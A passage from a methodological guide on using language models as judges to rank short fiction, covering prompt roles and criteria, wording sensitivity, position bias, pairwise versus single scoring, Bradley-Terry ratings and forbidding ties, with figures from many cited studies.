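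The range of quality in the set also affects how much models agree. In Moëll's study, DeepSeek R1 and Qwen QwQ ranked the 30 texts in similar orders, with a correlation of 0.805. But the set included both Virginia Woolf and an anonymous forum user, and it is easy to agree on which writes better. If the set had contained only the five literary texts, the two models might have agreed much less. A wide range is useful for checking that a model can tell strong writing from weak, but studying its taste requires stories close enough in quality for critics to disagree about them.

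### A checklist for assembling a set

1. Decide what the ranking is for. To test accuracy, choose stories that have independent human judgments. To study a model's preferences, new stories will do.
2. Use unpublished stories, or ones that appeared after the training data of every judge ends. Keep the texts offline until the last session is over.
3. After the scoring, ask each judge in a fresh session to name the author and title. Report the results with and without any stories it recognises.
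4. Record who drafted, edited and translated each story, including the version of any model involved and roughly how much it contributed.
5. Exclude judges from the same family as a contributing model, or report their rankings separately.
6. Remove titles, bylines, notes and any mention of AI involvement.
7. Translate every story in the same way. Have someone else retranslate two or three of them, and see whether their ranks change.
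8. Stick to one genre and limit the conclusions to it, or include several stories from each.
9. Keep the lengths close, for example between 1,800 and 2,200 words, and publish the word counts.
10. Use at least twenty or thirty stories if the aim is to link rank to a feature such as length or theme. Even thirty will reveal only fairly strong links.

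## Wording the role and the criteria

Otsuka wanted a prompt that steered the models as little as possible. Other researchers have told model judges much more about whom to imitate and what to reward. In *Automated Creativity Evaluation for Large Language Models*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had models compare machine-written stories with stories from *The New Yorker* on 14 tests of creativity. In *Literary Language Mashup*, Aleman Manzanarez, Monroy and colleagues (2026) had some models judge very short Spanish stories as literary experts and others as keen readers. The table compares their prompts with Otsuka's and with the training grader's prompt from *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*.

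| Prompt | Role | Standards supplied | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Otsuka | "You are a literary critic" | Four criteria without weights | Score ten stories |
| Li and colleagues | "an experienced and impartial literary critic" | Background on the aspect of creativity being tested | Analyse two stories, then pick one of five verdicts |
| Aleman Manzanarez and colleagues, expert | A literary expert | Critical theory, narratology, style, symbolism and more | Answer questions and assess whether to publish |
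| Aleman Manzanarez and colleagues, enthusiast | A keen reader of Cortázar, Borges, Bolaño and three others | None listed | Answer the same questions |
| *Efficiently Aligning Language Models* | An expert evaluator of creative writing | Demands coherence and technique, dislikes clichés and explicit philosophising, has no preference about themes | Critique one story, then score it |

The enthusiast prompt lists no standards, but it names Borges and Cortázar, who are known for short, fantastic tales, so a model that follows the prompt may favour stories like theirs. The training grader penalises philosophising, which could matter a great deal for science fiction. A story in which a robot explains the nature of consciousness might score well with Otsuka's critic but lose points with this grader.

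A model given a role doesn't necessarily judge as people in that role do. Aleman Manzanarez and colleagues report that five literature professors gave six human-written stories an average of about 2.6 out of 5, while models in the expert role averaged about 3.8. The study can't show how the role affected the scores, because it used the enthusiast prompt with a different set of models and different stories.

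### What a role changes

*PeerCheck* (2026) had three models review academic papers as an industry expert, an undergraduate, a professor and a PhD student. DeepSeek-V3 stayed conservative in every role, while GPT-4o was more generous as an industry expert. In that role, GPT-4o also stressed "scalability" and "real-world" use, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet shifted towards "applications". Some of the characteristic words in a model critic's comments may therefore come from its assigned role.

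In *Poller* (2026), models graded how well a reader had understood a poem. When GPT-4-Turbo played the poem's author, its average score fell from 93.46 to 89.60, the largest drop of any model in the study. A lower average doesn't change a ranking of stories if every story loses the same number of points.

Many personas also contain instructions. *SLMJury* (2026), a test of small models as judges, tells its strict reviewer to lower the score when uncertain and its lenient teacher to reward effort. If the two rank a set of stories differently, either the role or the instructions could be the reason.

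Incidental remarks in a prompt can also have large effects. In *Next-Generation Large Language Models Still Aren't Beating "The Gap"*, a blogger reports that Gemini 3 gave the blogger's own 450,000-word novel 87 out of 100. When the blogger added a sentence saying that the publisher had rejected the author's other work 14 times, the score fell to 35. The blogger ran each prompt only once, but a 52-point drop is large. By comparison, when Claude Opus 4.1 graded the same short story repeatedly for *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, its scores had a standard deviation of only 4 to 5 points. A ranking prompt should leave out the stories' history and the researcher's reasons for ranking them.

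### What the criteria change

The small trained judges that failed Nik Khah and Bahreini's scrambled-story check, described earlier, failed because the question used the word "creative". An OLMo-2 model trained on example answers preferred the real story in 47% of pairs when asked which was "more creative", and in 97% when asked which was "better". Putting the question in the model's usual chat format made no difference. Nik Khah and Bahreini suggest that the Zephyr version that preferred scrambled text took "creative" to mean "unusual".

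The choice of word also reversed a preference for length among intact stories. The final version of OLMo-2 tended to favour longer stories when the prompt said "more creative" and shorter ones when it said "better". A researcher who had used only one of these words could have concluded that the model had a general preference for long or short stories.

The choice of criteria can also change the winner when the judges are human. In *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (2026), three students of Korean language and literature scored essays with a 100-point rubric. The AI essays had the higher average total because they scored better on organisation and formal features. The student essays came first or tied for first on both creativity criteria and on natural phrasing. A rubric with more points for creativity might have put the student essays ahead.

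Otsuka's prompt leaves the model to decide how much each criterion counts. Suppose a model would give "The Orchard" 9 for structure and 6 for originality, and "The Signal" the reverse. The winner then depends on which criterion the model weights more heavily. The ranking can show which one that is, but not whether the model would have considered originality at all without being prompted to.

Removing the criteria doesn't necessarily make the judgments worse. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026) found that models agreed better with human raters on a single overall score than on separate traits. For the traits, short keyword lists generally worked better than long guidelines.

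### How much a paraphrase changes

A paraphrase asks the same question, so any change it causes in a judge's answers is unwanted. In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) gave 25 model judges the same items under two wordings, such as "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?" They also repeated each wording unchanged to measure how often a judge's answers changed anyway. The table shows how much further agreement fell when the wording changed, averaged over the judges whose repeated answers were consistent enough to compare.

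| Task | Loss of agreement (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Rate a summary's coherence from 1 to 5 | 18.1 |
| Decide whether a statement is correct | 5.7 |
| Choose the better of two answers | 4.5 |
| Choose the more relevant of two passages | 3.4 |

Llama 4 Scout gave the same coherence rating 97% of the time when the prompt wording stayed the same, but only 64% of the time when it changed. None of the texts were fiction. The measure also counts any change in score as disagreement, so a wording that lowered every score by one point would reduce agreement to zero without changing the ranking.

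Small changes to individual scores can also disappear in averages. In *Who Judges the Judge?* (2025), leaving the list of valid scores out of a prompt moved about 30% of scores by one point, but the combined scores of a panel of judges hardly changed. The best evidence of stability with fiction comes from Liu and colleagues, who report that models rated the HANNA stories consistently under all four prompts, although those prompts shared the same criteria.

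Setting the temperature to zero can hide sensitivity to wording. Suppose that at a temperature of 1 a model picks "The Orchard" over "The Ferry" 60% of the time under one wording and 40% under another. At 0.2 those figures become 88% and 12%, and near zero the model always picks "The Orchard" under the first wording and "The Ferry" under the second. A researcher who repeats the comparison with only one wording would get the same winner every time.

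In *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges*, Feng, Meng and colleagues (2026) measured this effect with 40 pairs of chatbot answers and 48 wordings. When they lowered the temperature of one Qwen model from 1 to 0, the chance that two identical requests got different verdicts fell from 35% to under 1%, but the disagreement due to wording rose from 1.1 to 5.4 percentage points.

### Does a minimal prompt show the model's own values?

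Otsuka chose a minimal prompt because rankings made with detailed instructions might only measure how well a model follows them. Otsuka also points out that giving every model the same short prompt makes their rankings easier to compare, since different instructions can't be the reason they differ.

"You are a literary critic" instructs the model to imitate a type of person. The training data contains plenty of writing by critics, and the ranking may show what the model predicts a critic would say. The criteria are instructions too, and they supply some of the vocabulary in the comments. The model still has to interpret the criteria and decide how much each one counts. Those choices are worth studying, but they don't amount to a whole system of values.

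Models can interpret the same prompt differently. One model might take "originality" to mean a new premise and another an unusual style. They would then rank the stories differently even if they gave originality equal weight. Comparisons between models can also depend on the wording they share. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) ordered model judges from harshest to most lenient, then reworded the scoring guidelines and ordered them again. With Portuguese guidelines, the orders before and after rewording had a Kendall's tau of 0.89, meaning about one pair of judges in eighteen swapped places. With English guidelines, tau was 0.56, meaning more than one pair in five swapped places.

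When a prompt doesn't specify a role, a chat model judges as a helpful assistant, because developers train it to answer that way. Leaving out the role therefore doesn't make the judge neutral.

Detailed prompts can show which of a model's preferences persist despite instructions. If a model still ranks a clichéd story first after being told to dislike clichés, either its preference has survived the instruction or it doesn't recognise the clichés. DeepSeek-V3 gave conservative ratings in all four reviewer roles, which similarly suggests a lasting habit. A minimal prompt is a good starting point, but it can't distinguish such a habit from one that a single extra sentence would remove. The researcher has to vary the prompt to find out which preferences belong to the model.

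### Testing a preference with several prompts

The role and the criteria should vary separately. Three roles, each with and without the criteria, make six conditions:

- **Critic:** "You are a literary critic."
- **General reader:** "You are someone who reads short stories for pleasure."
- **No role:** the prompt begins with the request to evaluate the stories.
- **Criteria removed:** "Score each story by how good it is" replaces the four criteria, once for each role.

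The general reader is a useful contrast because human readers differ in a similar way. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) found two groups of readers who weighted features of a text differently, with literary critics mostly in one group. For a stronger contrast, a researcher could take the short prompts for a postcolonial critic and a feminist literary critic in *Multiperspectivity as a Resource for Narrative Similarity Prediction* (2026) and adapt them from comparing stories to ranking them. *Can Large Language Models Outperform Non-Experts in Poetry Evaluation?* (2025) provides a precedent for the no-role condition, since its prompts only ask for scores on one criterion at a time.

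Each condition needs at least three paraphrases, such as "Read these stories as a literary critic would." Three per condition makes 18 prompts, and running each prompt in five sessions gives 90 rankings per model. For a set as long as Otsuka's, the model would process about two million words. The scale, the rules about ties and the output format stay the same, and every condition uses the same set of shuffled story orders.

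With only one or two runs of each wording, random variation between runs can look like an effect of wording. Feng and colleagues treated copies of a single prompt as different wordings and ran each copy twice. The usual calculation showed a wording effect of about 4 percentage points, which disappeared when they corrected for the random variation.

Two more checks are quick to run. A scrambled copy of one story should come last under every wording, and any wording that ranks it higher is unusable. The researcher should also try an instruction that ought to change the ranking, such as "Prefer comic stories" if the set contains any. If the ranking stays the same, the model may be ignoring the instructions, and a ranking that is stable across wordings would then be little evidence of its preferences.

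The researcher should decide what counts as stable before seeing the results. One reasonable rule is that a model prefers "The Orchard" to "The Ferry" if it ranks it higher in at least 12 of the 15 sessions in every condition. A model that ordered the two at random would manage this in any one condition about 2% of the time, and almost never in all six. The exceptions are informative too:

| Result | Likely explanation |
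|---|---|
| The preference holds in all six conditions | It belongs to the model, at least for these two stories |
| It holds only in the critic role | The model is imitating a critic |
| It disappears without the criteria | The criteria produced it |
| It changes between paraphrases | The model is sensitive to wording |

For whole rankings, the researcher can compare the average Spearman correlation between sessions with the same prompt to the average between sessions with different prompts. Averages of 0.80 and 0.76 would mean that the wording hardly affects the rankings, while 0.80 and 0.40 would mean that it affects them a great deal.

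This comparison only works for a model that is already fairly consistent. Bellibatlu and colleagues did not interpret results from judges with less than 90% self-agreement, because that agreement had little room to fall. In Otsuka's study, Gemini's rankings barely agreed with one another even under a single prompt. A new wording could hardly have lowered that agreement, so Gemini might have looked unaffected by changes in the prompt.

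## Single scores, pairs or a complete ranking

A researcher with ten stories can ask a model to score each one separately, choose between pairs or rank all ten at once. These formats differ in cost, and the same model may rank the stories differently in each.

### What each format costs

The table shows the cost of one run for a set like Otsuka's, which has ten stories and about 23,000 words.

| Format | Prompts | Words of fiction to process | Result |
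|---|---|---|---|
| Single scores | 10 | 23,000 | Ten scores, often with ties |
| Pairs, one order | 45 | 207,000 | 45 winners |
| Pairs, both orders | 90 | 414,000 | 90 winners |
| One long prompt | 1 | 23,000 | A complete order |

Comparing pairs takes many prompts because each of the ten stories appears in nine pairs. Thirty stories would need 30 single scores but 435 pairs, or 870 prompts if each pair is shown in both orders.

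A researcher can rank stories by sorting their single scores, but the scores tend to bunch together. *A Multi-Task Evaluation of LLMs' Processing of Academic Text Input* (2025) concluded that scores squeezed into a narrow range can separate only texts that differ a lot in quality. Averaging several runs helps, since two stories that both usually score 84 may average 83.8 and 84.6.

Single scoring also has order effects. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found that judges who pick a score from a list of options favour scores in certain positions. When a prompt contained several criteria, as Otsuka's does, their order also mattered.

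Some ways of using pairs need fewer comparisons. A knockout tournament of ten stories, for example, takes only nine. *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (Guan and Du, 2026) used knockouts to pick the best of eight answers to mathematics and chess problems. This format finds a winner but gives little information about the order of the rest, and a strong story can go out early if it meets a stronger one.

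Comparing every story with one fixed reference story takes just as little compute, but the choice of reference can change the ranking. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) ranked 20 chatbots this way, using each in turn as the reference. On average, only 61% of the chatbots kept the same place from one ranking to another.

### Turning pairs into a scale

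The simplest way to rank stories from pairwise results is to count wins. The Bradley-Terry model, published in 1952, also estimates how far apart the stories are. It gives each story i a positive strength sᵢ and assumes that

P(i beats j) = sᵢ / (sᵢ + sⱼ).

Suppose a model compares each pair of three stories 30 times, 15 times in each order:

| Pair | Wins for the first | Wins for the second |
|---|---|---|
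| The Orchard and The Ferry | 20 | 10 |
| The Ferry and The Signal | 20 | 10 |
| The Orchard and The Signal | 24 | 6 |

Strengths of 4 for "The Orchard", 2 for "The Ferry" and 1 for "The Signal" fit these results exactly. "The Orchard" should beat "The Ferry" with probability 4/(4 + 2), or two times in three, and "The Signal" with probability 4/(4 + 1), or four times in five. Only the ratios matter, so strengths of 8, 4 and 2 would give the same probabilities. Real results rarely fit exactly, so software looks for the strengths that make the observed results most probable. If r is the logarithm of a story's strength s, the probability formula can be written as σ(r₁ − r₂), the form developers use when they train models on human preferences.

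The third pair is a check on the Bradley-Terry model. "The Orchard" beats "The Ferry" at odds of 2 to 1, and "The Ferry" beats "The Signal" at 2 to 1, so the model predicts odds of 4 to 1 for "The Orchard" over "The Signal". "The Orchard" won 24 of those 30 comparisons, which matches the prediction. If it had won 29, the order of the stories would be the same, but the distances between their scores would be doubtful.

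Bradley-Terry also requires weaker stories to win sometimes. At a temperature of zero, a model may pick "The Orchard" over "The Ferry" all 30 times. If the stronger story wins every comparison in the set, the best-fitting strengths grow further apart without limit, so the researcher still gets an order, but the distances are meaningless.

### Circular preferences

Now suppose that "The Signal" beats "The Orchard" 20 times out of 30, while the other two results stay the same. Each story has now won 30 of its 60 comparisons, so the best-fitting Bradley-Terry strengths are equal, and the model predicts 15 wins out of 30 for every pair. The three stories tie on the scale, although the judge chose one story twice as often as the other in every pair.

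Longer circles can also occur, but *Transitivity in Inhomogeneous Random Tournaments* (2026) notes that each one contains a circle of three, so a researcher only has to look for those. Ten stories contain 120 groups of three, and a formula replaces checking them by hand. If each pair has one winner and w is a story's number of wins, the number of circles of three is 120 minus the sum of w(w − 1)/2 over all ten stories. Win totals of 9, 8, 7, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 give no circles. Totals of 9, 8, 7, 5, 5, 5, 3, 2, 1 and 0 give one, among the three stories with five wins each. Ten stories can produce at most 40, and a judge that tossed a coin for every pair would produce about 30.

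Xu and colleagues looked for circles in comparisons of general chatbot answers. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, between 4% and 8.5% of the groups of three were inconsistent, and the rate was highest when the three chatbots were about equally good. With GPT-3.5-Turbo, the rate was 21% to 23% whatever the gap in quality, close to the 25% that coin tosses would give. A study of taste needs stories that are close in quality, and these are therefore the most likely to form circles.

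Position bias was part of the cause of these circles. GPT-4-Turbo produced fewer of them when Xu and colleagues averaged its verdicts over both orders than when they chose one order at random. But it still produced some circles from verdicts that stayed the same when the order was swapped. Xu and colleagues suggest that a judge may apply different criteria to different pairs. It might prefer "The Orchard" to "The Ferry" for its prose, "The Ferry" to "The Signal" for its plot, and "The Signal" to "The Orchard" for its premise. Asking the judge to reason step by step reduced position bias but led to more circles.

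Some ranking methods can handle circles. *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026) compares five, including one that chooses the order contradicting the fewest pairwise results. That method works when the results are mostly consistent, with only a few circles. It can't choose an order for the three stories above, because three different orders each contradict only one result. Researchers should report the number of circles along with the ranking. A complete ranking from one prompt doesn't show any circular preferences the model may have.

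### Ninety poems, one at a time and in batches

In *Can Large Language Models Outperform Non-Experts in Poetry Evaluation?*, Sawicki, Grześ and colleagues compared several formats on the same 90 poems. Thirty came from *Poetry* magazine, 30 from magazines that pay $5 to $10 a poem, and 30 from a beginners' forum where they had received no praise. The researchers used these three tiers as the standard of quality. The table shows how well Claude 3 Opus, a 2024 model, matched them.

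| Format | Readings per poem | Rank correlation with tier |
|---|---|---|
| One poem per prompt, assigned to a tier | 1 | 0.57 |
| 90 poems per prompt, ranked by quality | 10 | 0.57 |
| 15 poems per prompt, scored from 1 to 5 for quality | about 17 | 0.85 |
| 15 poems per prompt, ranked by quality | about 17 | 0.87 |

For comparison, when non-experts rated the same poems for quality in an earlier study, their ratings had a correlation of −0.33 with the tiers.

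Sawicki and colleagues attribute much of the improvement to forced ranking, because it stops a model from giving everything a middling grade. When Claude judged the poems one at a time, it put 47 of the 90 in the middle tier. But the scores and ranks in the last two rows came from the same answers, and their results differ by only 0.02. For GPT-4o, the ranks did better than the scores on quality (0.82 against 0.77) and worse on creativity (0.72 against 0.77). The prompts with all 90 poems also required a ranking, but they did no better than single judgments.

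The batches had other advantages. Each poem got about 17 readings across 100 different batches, while the single judgments used one reading per poem. The single judgments also used a different question, where a poem would be published rather than how good it was. Every batch contained exactly five poems from each tier, and the model had to give the worst poem in the batch a 1 and the best a 5. That instruction works well when every batch has the same mix of good and bad, but a researcher can't build such batches without already knowing which stories are good.

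Batch size probably did matter for quality. Even if all of Claude's errors were random, going from 10 readings to 17 could raise a correlation of 0.57 only to about 0.67, well short of the observed 0.87. For creativity, the correlation rose from 0.63 with 90 poems to 0.72 with 15, and the extra readings alone could account for that increase.

Long lists also failed more often. Claude left out or repeated poems in about one in five attempts to rank all 90. GPT-4o succeeded in 3 attempts out of 20 with 90 poems, 17 out of 20 with 30, and every time with 15. Newer models may do better, but it's still worth checking that every story appears exactly once.

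Other comparisons of scoring with ranking give little reason to expect a large difference:

- Al Rabeyah, Góes and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Agree on the Creativity Evaluation of Alternative Uses?*, had four models judge unusual uses for objects such as a paperclip. The models' judgments had an average correlation above 0.7 with one another, both when they scored the ideas and when they ranked them. These figures compare averages of five ideas each, which hide errors about single ideas.
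- *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) found that comparing papers matched human scores better than scoring them singly. The advantage disappeared after recalibration. Comparison had put the scores at a better level without putting the papers in a better order.

For a study that only needs an order, then, well-averaged single scores may be as good as pairs.

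### Position bias in pairs

*Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on position bias in fiction. Model judges compared pairs of creative texts in English and Chinese, averaging about 3,500 tokens per text, once in each order. The table shows how often a judge contradicted itself by choosing the same position both times.

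| Judge | Contradictory verdicts |
|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.6 | 10.6% |
| Qwen3-32B without thinking | 16.0% |
| GLM-5.1 | 17.9% |
| Qwen3-32B with thinking | 21.3% |
| Qwen3-Max | 43.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 46.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 62.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 78.7% |

A judge that chose at random would contradict itself on half the pairs when their order was reversed. DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GPT-4o-mini contradicted themselves more often than that, so for many pairs, position must have influenced them more than anything in the texts. If a study had asked these two judges about each pair only once, most of its winners would have depended on which text came first.

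Researchers need to test a judge on the kind of text it will rank, even if the model is recent or reasons at length before answering. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that such "thinking" models are almost immune to position bias. On these creative texts, however, Qwen3-32B contradicted itself slightly more often with thinking than without.

Rates for shorter texts fall in a similar range. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) found contradictions in 24% to 53% of summary pairs when judges had to choose a winner.

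A judge can give inconsistent verdicts on many pairs and still produce a usable ranking, because errors in opposite directions partly cancel out. *LCES* (2025) scored student essays from pairwise comparisons. On one set of essays, the small model Mistral-7B changed its verdict in 51.4% of pairs when the order of the two essays was reversed. Correcting for position raised its agreement with human graders only from 0.510 to 0.536 (1 is perfect). For GPT-4o-mini, the correction made almost no difference.

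When two verdicts on a pair contradict each other, the researcher can give each story half a win. Guan and Du instead picked one verdict at random. A random choice makes sense in a knockout, where one story has to advance, but it only adds noise to a ranking.

### Position bias in lists

A model may judge the stories near the end of a long prompt less carefully than those near the beginning. The clearest tests come from search engines, where a model scores many short passages for relevance in one prompt. In *Batched Self-Consistency Improves LLM Relevance Assessment and Ranking* (2025), models given 90 passages at once almost stopped distinguishing relevant passages from irrelevant ones towards the end of the list, but with 30 passages they did about equally well throughout. A set of ten stories has fewer but much longer items, so these numbers can't be carried over to fiction.

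When a prompt contains several stories, each story's score also depends on the others. Frohmann, Alavi and colleagues (2026), in *Equal Ranking Quality, Different Decisions*, found that when models score several texts together, the scores change with the order of the texts and with which other texts are present. In one test, a model scored several answers to each question, in ten random orders. For 65.4% of the questions, whether its top choice was correct depended on the order. None of the prompt changes they tried removed the effect of order.

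Otsuka's judges scored all ten stories in one answer, so both effects could have influenced their scores. Using the same order in every session would only hide the effect of order, because every session would have the same bias.

Frohmann and colleagues measure sensitivity to order as (1 − average tau)/2, where tau is Kendall's correlation between rankings from different orders. This equals the share of pairs that change places. If tau averages 0.7, the value is 0.15, so rankings of ten stories from two shuffles differ on roughly 7 of the 45 pairs. Their models always gave the same scores for the same prompt, but a chat model at an ordinary temperature doesn't. The researcher should therefore also repeat one order several times and subtract the disagreement that appears without shuffling.

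### Shuffling and balanced orders

The usual way to reduce the effect of story order is to run the prompt with the stories in several orders and average the results. A pair has only two possible orders, so both can be run, but ten stories have 3,628,800, so the researcher has to choose a few.

Random shuffles are easy to produce, but they don't spread stories evenly across positions. With ten stories and ten shuffles, a given story has a 35% chance of never appearing first. A balanced design avoids this by putting each story in each position equally often. *Hearing the Order* (2025) mentions the simplest version, cyclic orders, in which each item moves along one place from one prompt to the next. Ten stories then need ten prompts. But Story B directly follows Story A in nine of those prompts, so if A is outstanding, B may suffer by comparison in all nine.

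A slightly different pattern balances the neighbours as well. Here it is for four stories:

| Prompt | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | D | C |
| 2 | B | C | A | D |
| 3 | C | D | B | A |
| 4 | D | A | C | B |

For ten stories, the first prompt uses the order A, B, J, C, I, D, H, E, G, F. Each later prompt replaces every letter with the next one, and J with A. Across the ten prompts, every story appears once in each place and comes directly after every other story exactly once.

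If appearing first in the prompt adds two points to any story's score, and each story appears first once, every story gets the same two points and the averages keep the right order. Balancing positions this way works less well when position affects some stories more than others, for instance if a slow opening lowers a story's score more when the story comes late in the prompt.

The design also measures the position bias it removes. Each story appears once in each position over the ten prompts, so without position bias the average score for each position should be about the same. If the first position averages 88 and the last 83, the judge is giving higher scores to stories that appear early. The ten prompts total 230,000 words, at 23,000 words each, which is still less than comparing all the pairs in both orders would require.

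For larger sets, the researcher can combine shuffling with batches, for example by randomly splitting thirty stories into three batches of ten and making a new split each round. After ten rounds, or 30 prompts, each story has ten scores, and any two stories have shared a batch about three times on average. The batches change each round because a good story may rank fifth in a strong batch and first in a weak one.

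### A leaderboard that switched to pairs

Lech Mazur's writing benchmark ranks language models by the stories they write, and it has used both single scores and pairs. Each story must include ten assigned elements, such as a character, an object and a tone. Epoch AI's *Lech Mazur Writing* describes the original version, in which each model wrote 500 stories of about 400 to 500 words. Seven model judges scored every story on 16 questions, and the result was the average, on a scale from 0 to 10.

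The current version has model judges compare two stories written for the same ten elements and rate how much better one is than the other. It corrects these margins for any tendency to favour the story shown first, then combines them into ratings with a method named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone. This method resembles Bradley-Terry but assumes that a judge's impressions follow a bell curve. GPT-5.4 ranked first among 23 models in the April 2026 round.

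The leaderboard also lists Bradley-Terry values for reference, and two of them show how that method can fail. Ernie 5 and Grok 4.1 Fast both have a value of −14.98, far below the next lowest, −4.74, yet they rank 17th and 18th of 23 in the main ratings. Identical extreme values are typical of competitors with no recorded wins, because their estimated strength has no lower limit unless the software sets one.

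Another disadvantage of pairwise ratings is that they are relative to the models in the pool. A model's rating can change when others join or leave, even if its stories stay the same. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, needs a fixed scale for its index of AI capabilities, so it stopped updating its copy of the results and kept the scores from August 2025. Similarly, if a researcher rating ten stories adds five weak ones, the original ten may all get higher ratings without having improved.

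### Choosing a format

An editor who wants one story out of ten can combine formats. Single scores, averaged over a few runs, are enough to discard the weakest six. The remaining four make six pairs, or 12 prompts if each pair is shown in both orders. This reserves pairwise comparison, which needs more prompts, for the close decisions.

Single scores are also the best choice when the set will grow, since adding a story doesn't change the existing scores. Pairs are better for testing whether a model prefers quiet endings to dramatic ones, because a researcher can show it the two versions of a story side by side, in both orders, without ranking anything else.

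Complete rankings suit studies like Otsuka's, which compare different models' rankings. They take little enough computation to repeat many times, and every session gives a ranking of the same kind. The order in which the stories are presented should be balanced across sessions, and batches are safer for more than ten or fifteen stories.

Scoring the same stories singly is a useful check, whichever format the researcher chooses. If the average single scores and the average ranks from the long prompt have a Spearman correlation of 0.9, the format has little effect on the model's preferences. If the correlation is 0.4 even though each format gives stable averages, the model judges stories differently when they share a prompt, and researchers have to specify the format when they make claims about its taste.

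## Forbidding ties and requiring a spread of scores

A complete ranking cannot contain ties, even between stories that the model would score equally. For closely matched stories, Otsuka's prompt says "you must determine relative superiority and assign distinct scores". It also requires at least 10 points between the highest and lowest scores.

These rules produce an order whether or not the model prefers one story to another. In Otsuka's study, Gemini 2.5 Flash ranked the ten stories seven times, placing one story above another 315 times in all, but its scores reliably separated only one of the 45 pairs. A no-ties rule may bring out a weak preference or impose an arbitrary order, and a single ranking looks the same in both cases.

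### Preferences that separate scores hide

The best evidence for forcing a choice comes from Landesberg (2026), *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*. GPT-5 scored chatbot answers one at a time from 0 to 100, then compared 7,000 pairs of them directly. Landesberg checked the scores and the comparisons against the dataset's reference scores.

| | Separate scores | Direct comparison |
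|---|---|---|
| Pairs that tied | 59.8% | 3.9% |
| Agreement with the reference, leaving out ties | 75.2% | 81.1% |
| Agreement with the reference, counting a tie as half right | 60.5% | 80.6% |

Scores given separately tied so often because GPT-5 used only about 20 different values on the whole scale. In 3,662 pairs, GPT-5 gave both answers the same score although their reference scores differed. When it compared these answers directly, it chose the one with the higher reference score 78.5% of the time. It did so in 66.3% of cases when the reference scores were close and 94.1% when they were far apart. Guessing would give 50%, so GPT-5 could detect a difference between many of the answers it had scored as tied.

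Two of Otsuka's judges also tie often when they score texts separately. On a smaller set of 500 prompts, Claude Sonnet 4 gave equal scores to 59.7% of pairs and Gemini 2.5 Flash to 55.2%. If they tied as often on stories, a study that allowed ties would have left many pairs of stories unranked.

However, Landesberg did not test a strict no-ties rule. The comparison prompt listed a tie among the permitted answers but told the model not to choose it "unless the responses are truly indistinguishable". The results support asking for a direct comparison and discouraging ties, which is milder than Otsuka's rule. The material was also easier to judge than fiction, because a chatbot answer can be wrong or ignore the question, and 500 of the pairs set a normal answer against a deliberately bad one.

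Direct comparison didn't always lead to better choices, either. When GPT-5 chose the best of four answers by comparing every pair, it achieved 68.6% of the improvement that perfect choices would have brought over random ones, compared with 79.8% when it scored each answer separately. GPT-4.1-mini also did worse with comparisons, at 12.3% against 26.2%. These tests were small, with 40 prompts for GPT-5 and 100 for GPT-4.1-mini.

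Averaging repeated scores is another way to break ties. After one round of scoring, at least two of the four answers shared the top score in 99% of prompts. After five rounds, the averages tied at the top in only 29%. Accuracy in choosing the best answer rose only from 48.4% to 51.4%, which means many of the ties must have been broken more or less at random.

A tie-break can also depend on something other than quality. Landesberg adjusted the scores of five judges with a formula that included the length of each answer. This broke many ties and slightly improved the final choices, but agreement with the reference on individual pairs fell by 3.7 percentage points. A model that must choose between two equally good stories might likewise go by length.

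### When models can answer "equal"

Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) argue against forced choices in *Mind the Gap*. They asked 24 models which of two values, such as privacy and truthfulness, should take priority when they conflict. The models could also give a neutral answer, either that both values mattered equally or that it depended on the situation. The share of neutral answers ranged from 48.2% to 100% across models, and a study that offered only the two values would have recorded all of these as preferences.

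Those extra preferences can make a ranking worse. Mahajan and colleagues compared each model's ranking of 16 values with one they inferred from its choices in 3,000 concrete dilemmas. When the models had to choose a side in both tasks, the Spearman correlation between Llama 3.1 405B's two rankings was about 0.2. When the first task allowed neutral answers, which the researchers left out of the ranking, the correlation rose to about 0.7, apparently because the forced answers had added noise.

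When neutral answers were also allowed in the dilemmas, the correlation instead fell to around zero or below for many models, because too few decisive choices remained to build a reliable ranking. A researcher who permits ties may therefore record each comparison more accurately but be unable to produce a usable ranking.

The high rate of neutral answers doesn't carry over directly to fiction. Whether privacy matters more than truthfulness depends on the situation, but which of two finished stories is better depends on it less. A chat model may also answer "it depends" because it was trained to be cautious, even if it would choose the same side every time when forced to pick one.

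A model that is allowed to declare ties may rarely do so. In *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets*, Sharifymoghaddam, Upadhyay and colleagues (2025) compared GPT-4.1's judgments with those of human users on 5,103 pairs of answers from chatbots with web search. The users called 20.5% of the pairs ties and said both answers were bad in another 11.4%. GPT-4.1 could also declare a tie but did so in only 4.25% of pairs. In 1,102 cases it chose the answer the user had rejected.

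The prompts may explain part of this difference. GPT-4.1's prompt defined a tie narrowly, as two answers that cited the same sources and gave nearly identical information. Mahajan and colleagues listed "equal" and "depends" as ordinary options alongside the two values. The studies also used different models and material, so we can't be sure the wording explains all of the difference, but a test for ties should at least offer a tie as a normal answer.

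Researchers also disagree about how forced choice affects measured preferences in general. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) reviews the dispute. It cites Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, who corrected for the order and labels of the options and found that models' survey answers became nearly random. Kabir and colleagues found that cultural leanings grew stronger when models could answer freely, while Moore and colleagues found similar consistency in forced and free answers. So there is no standard correction for turning a forced ranking into a free one.

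### A fixed answer can look like neutrality

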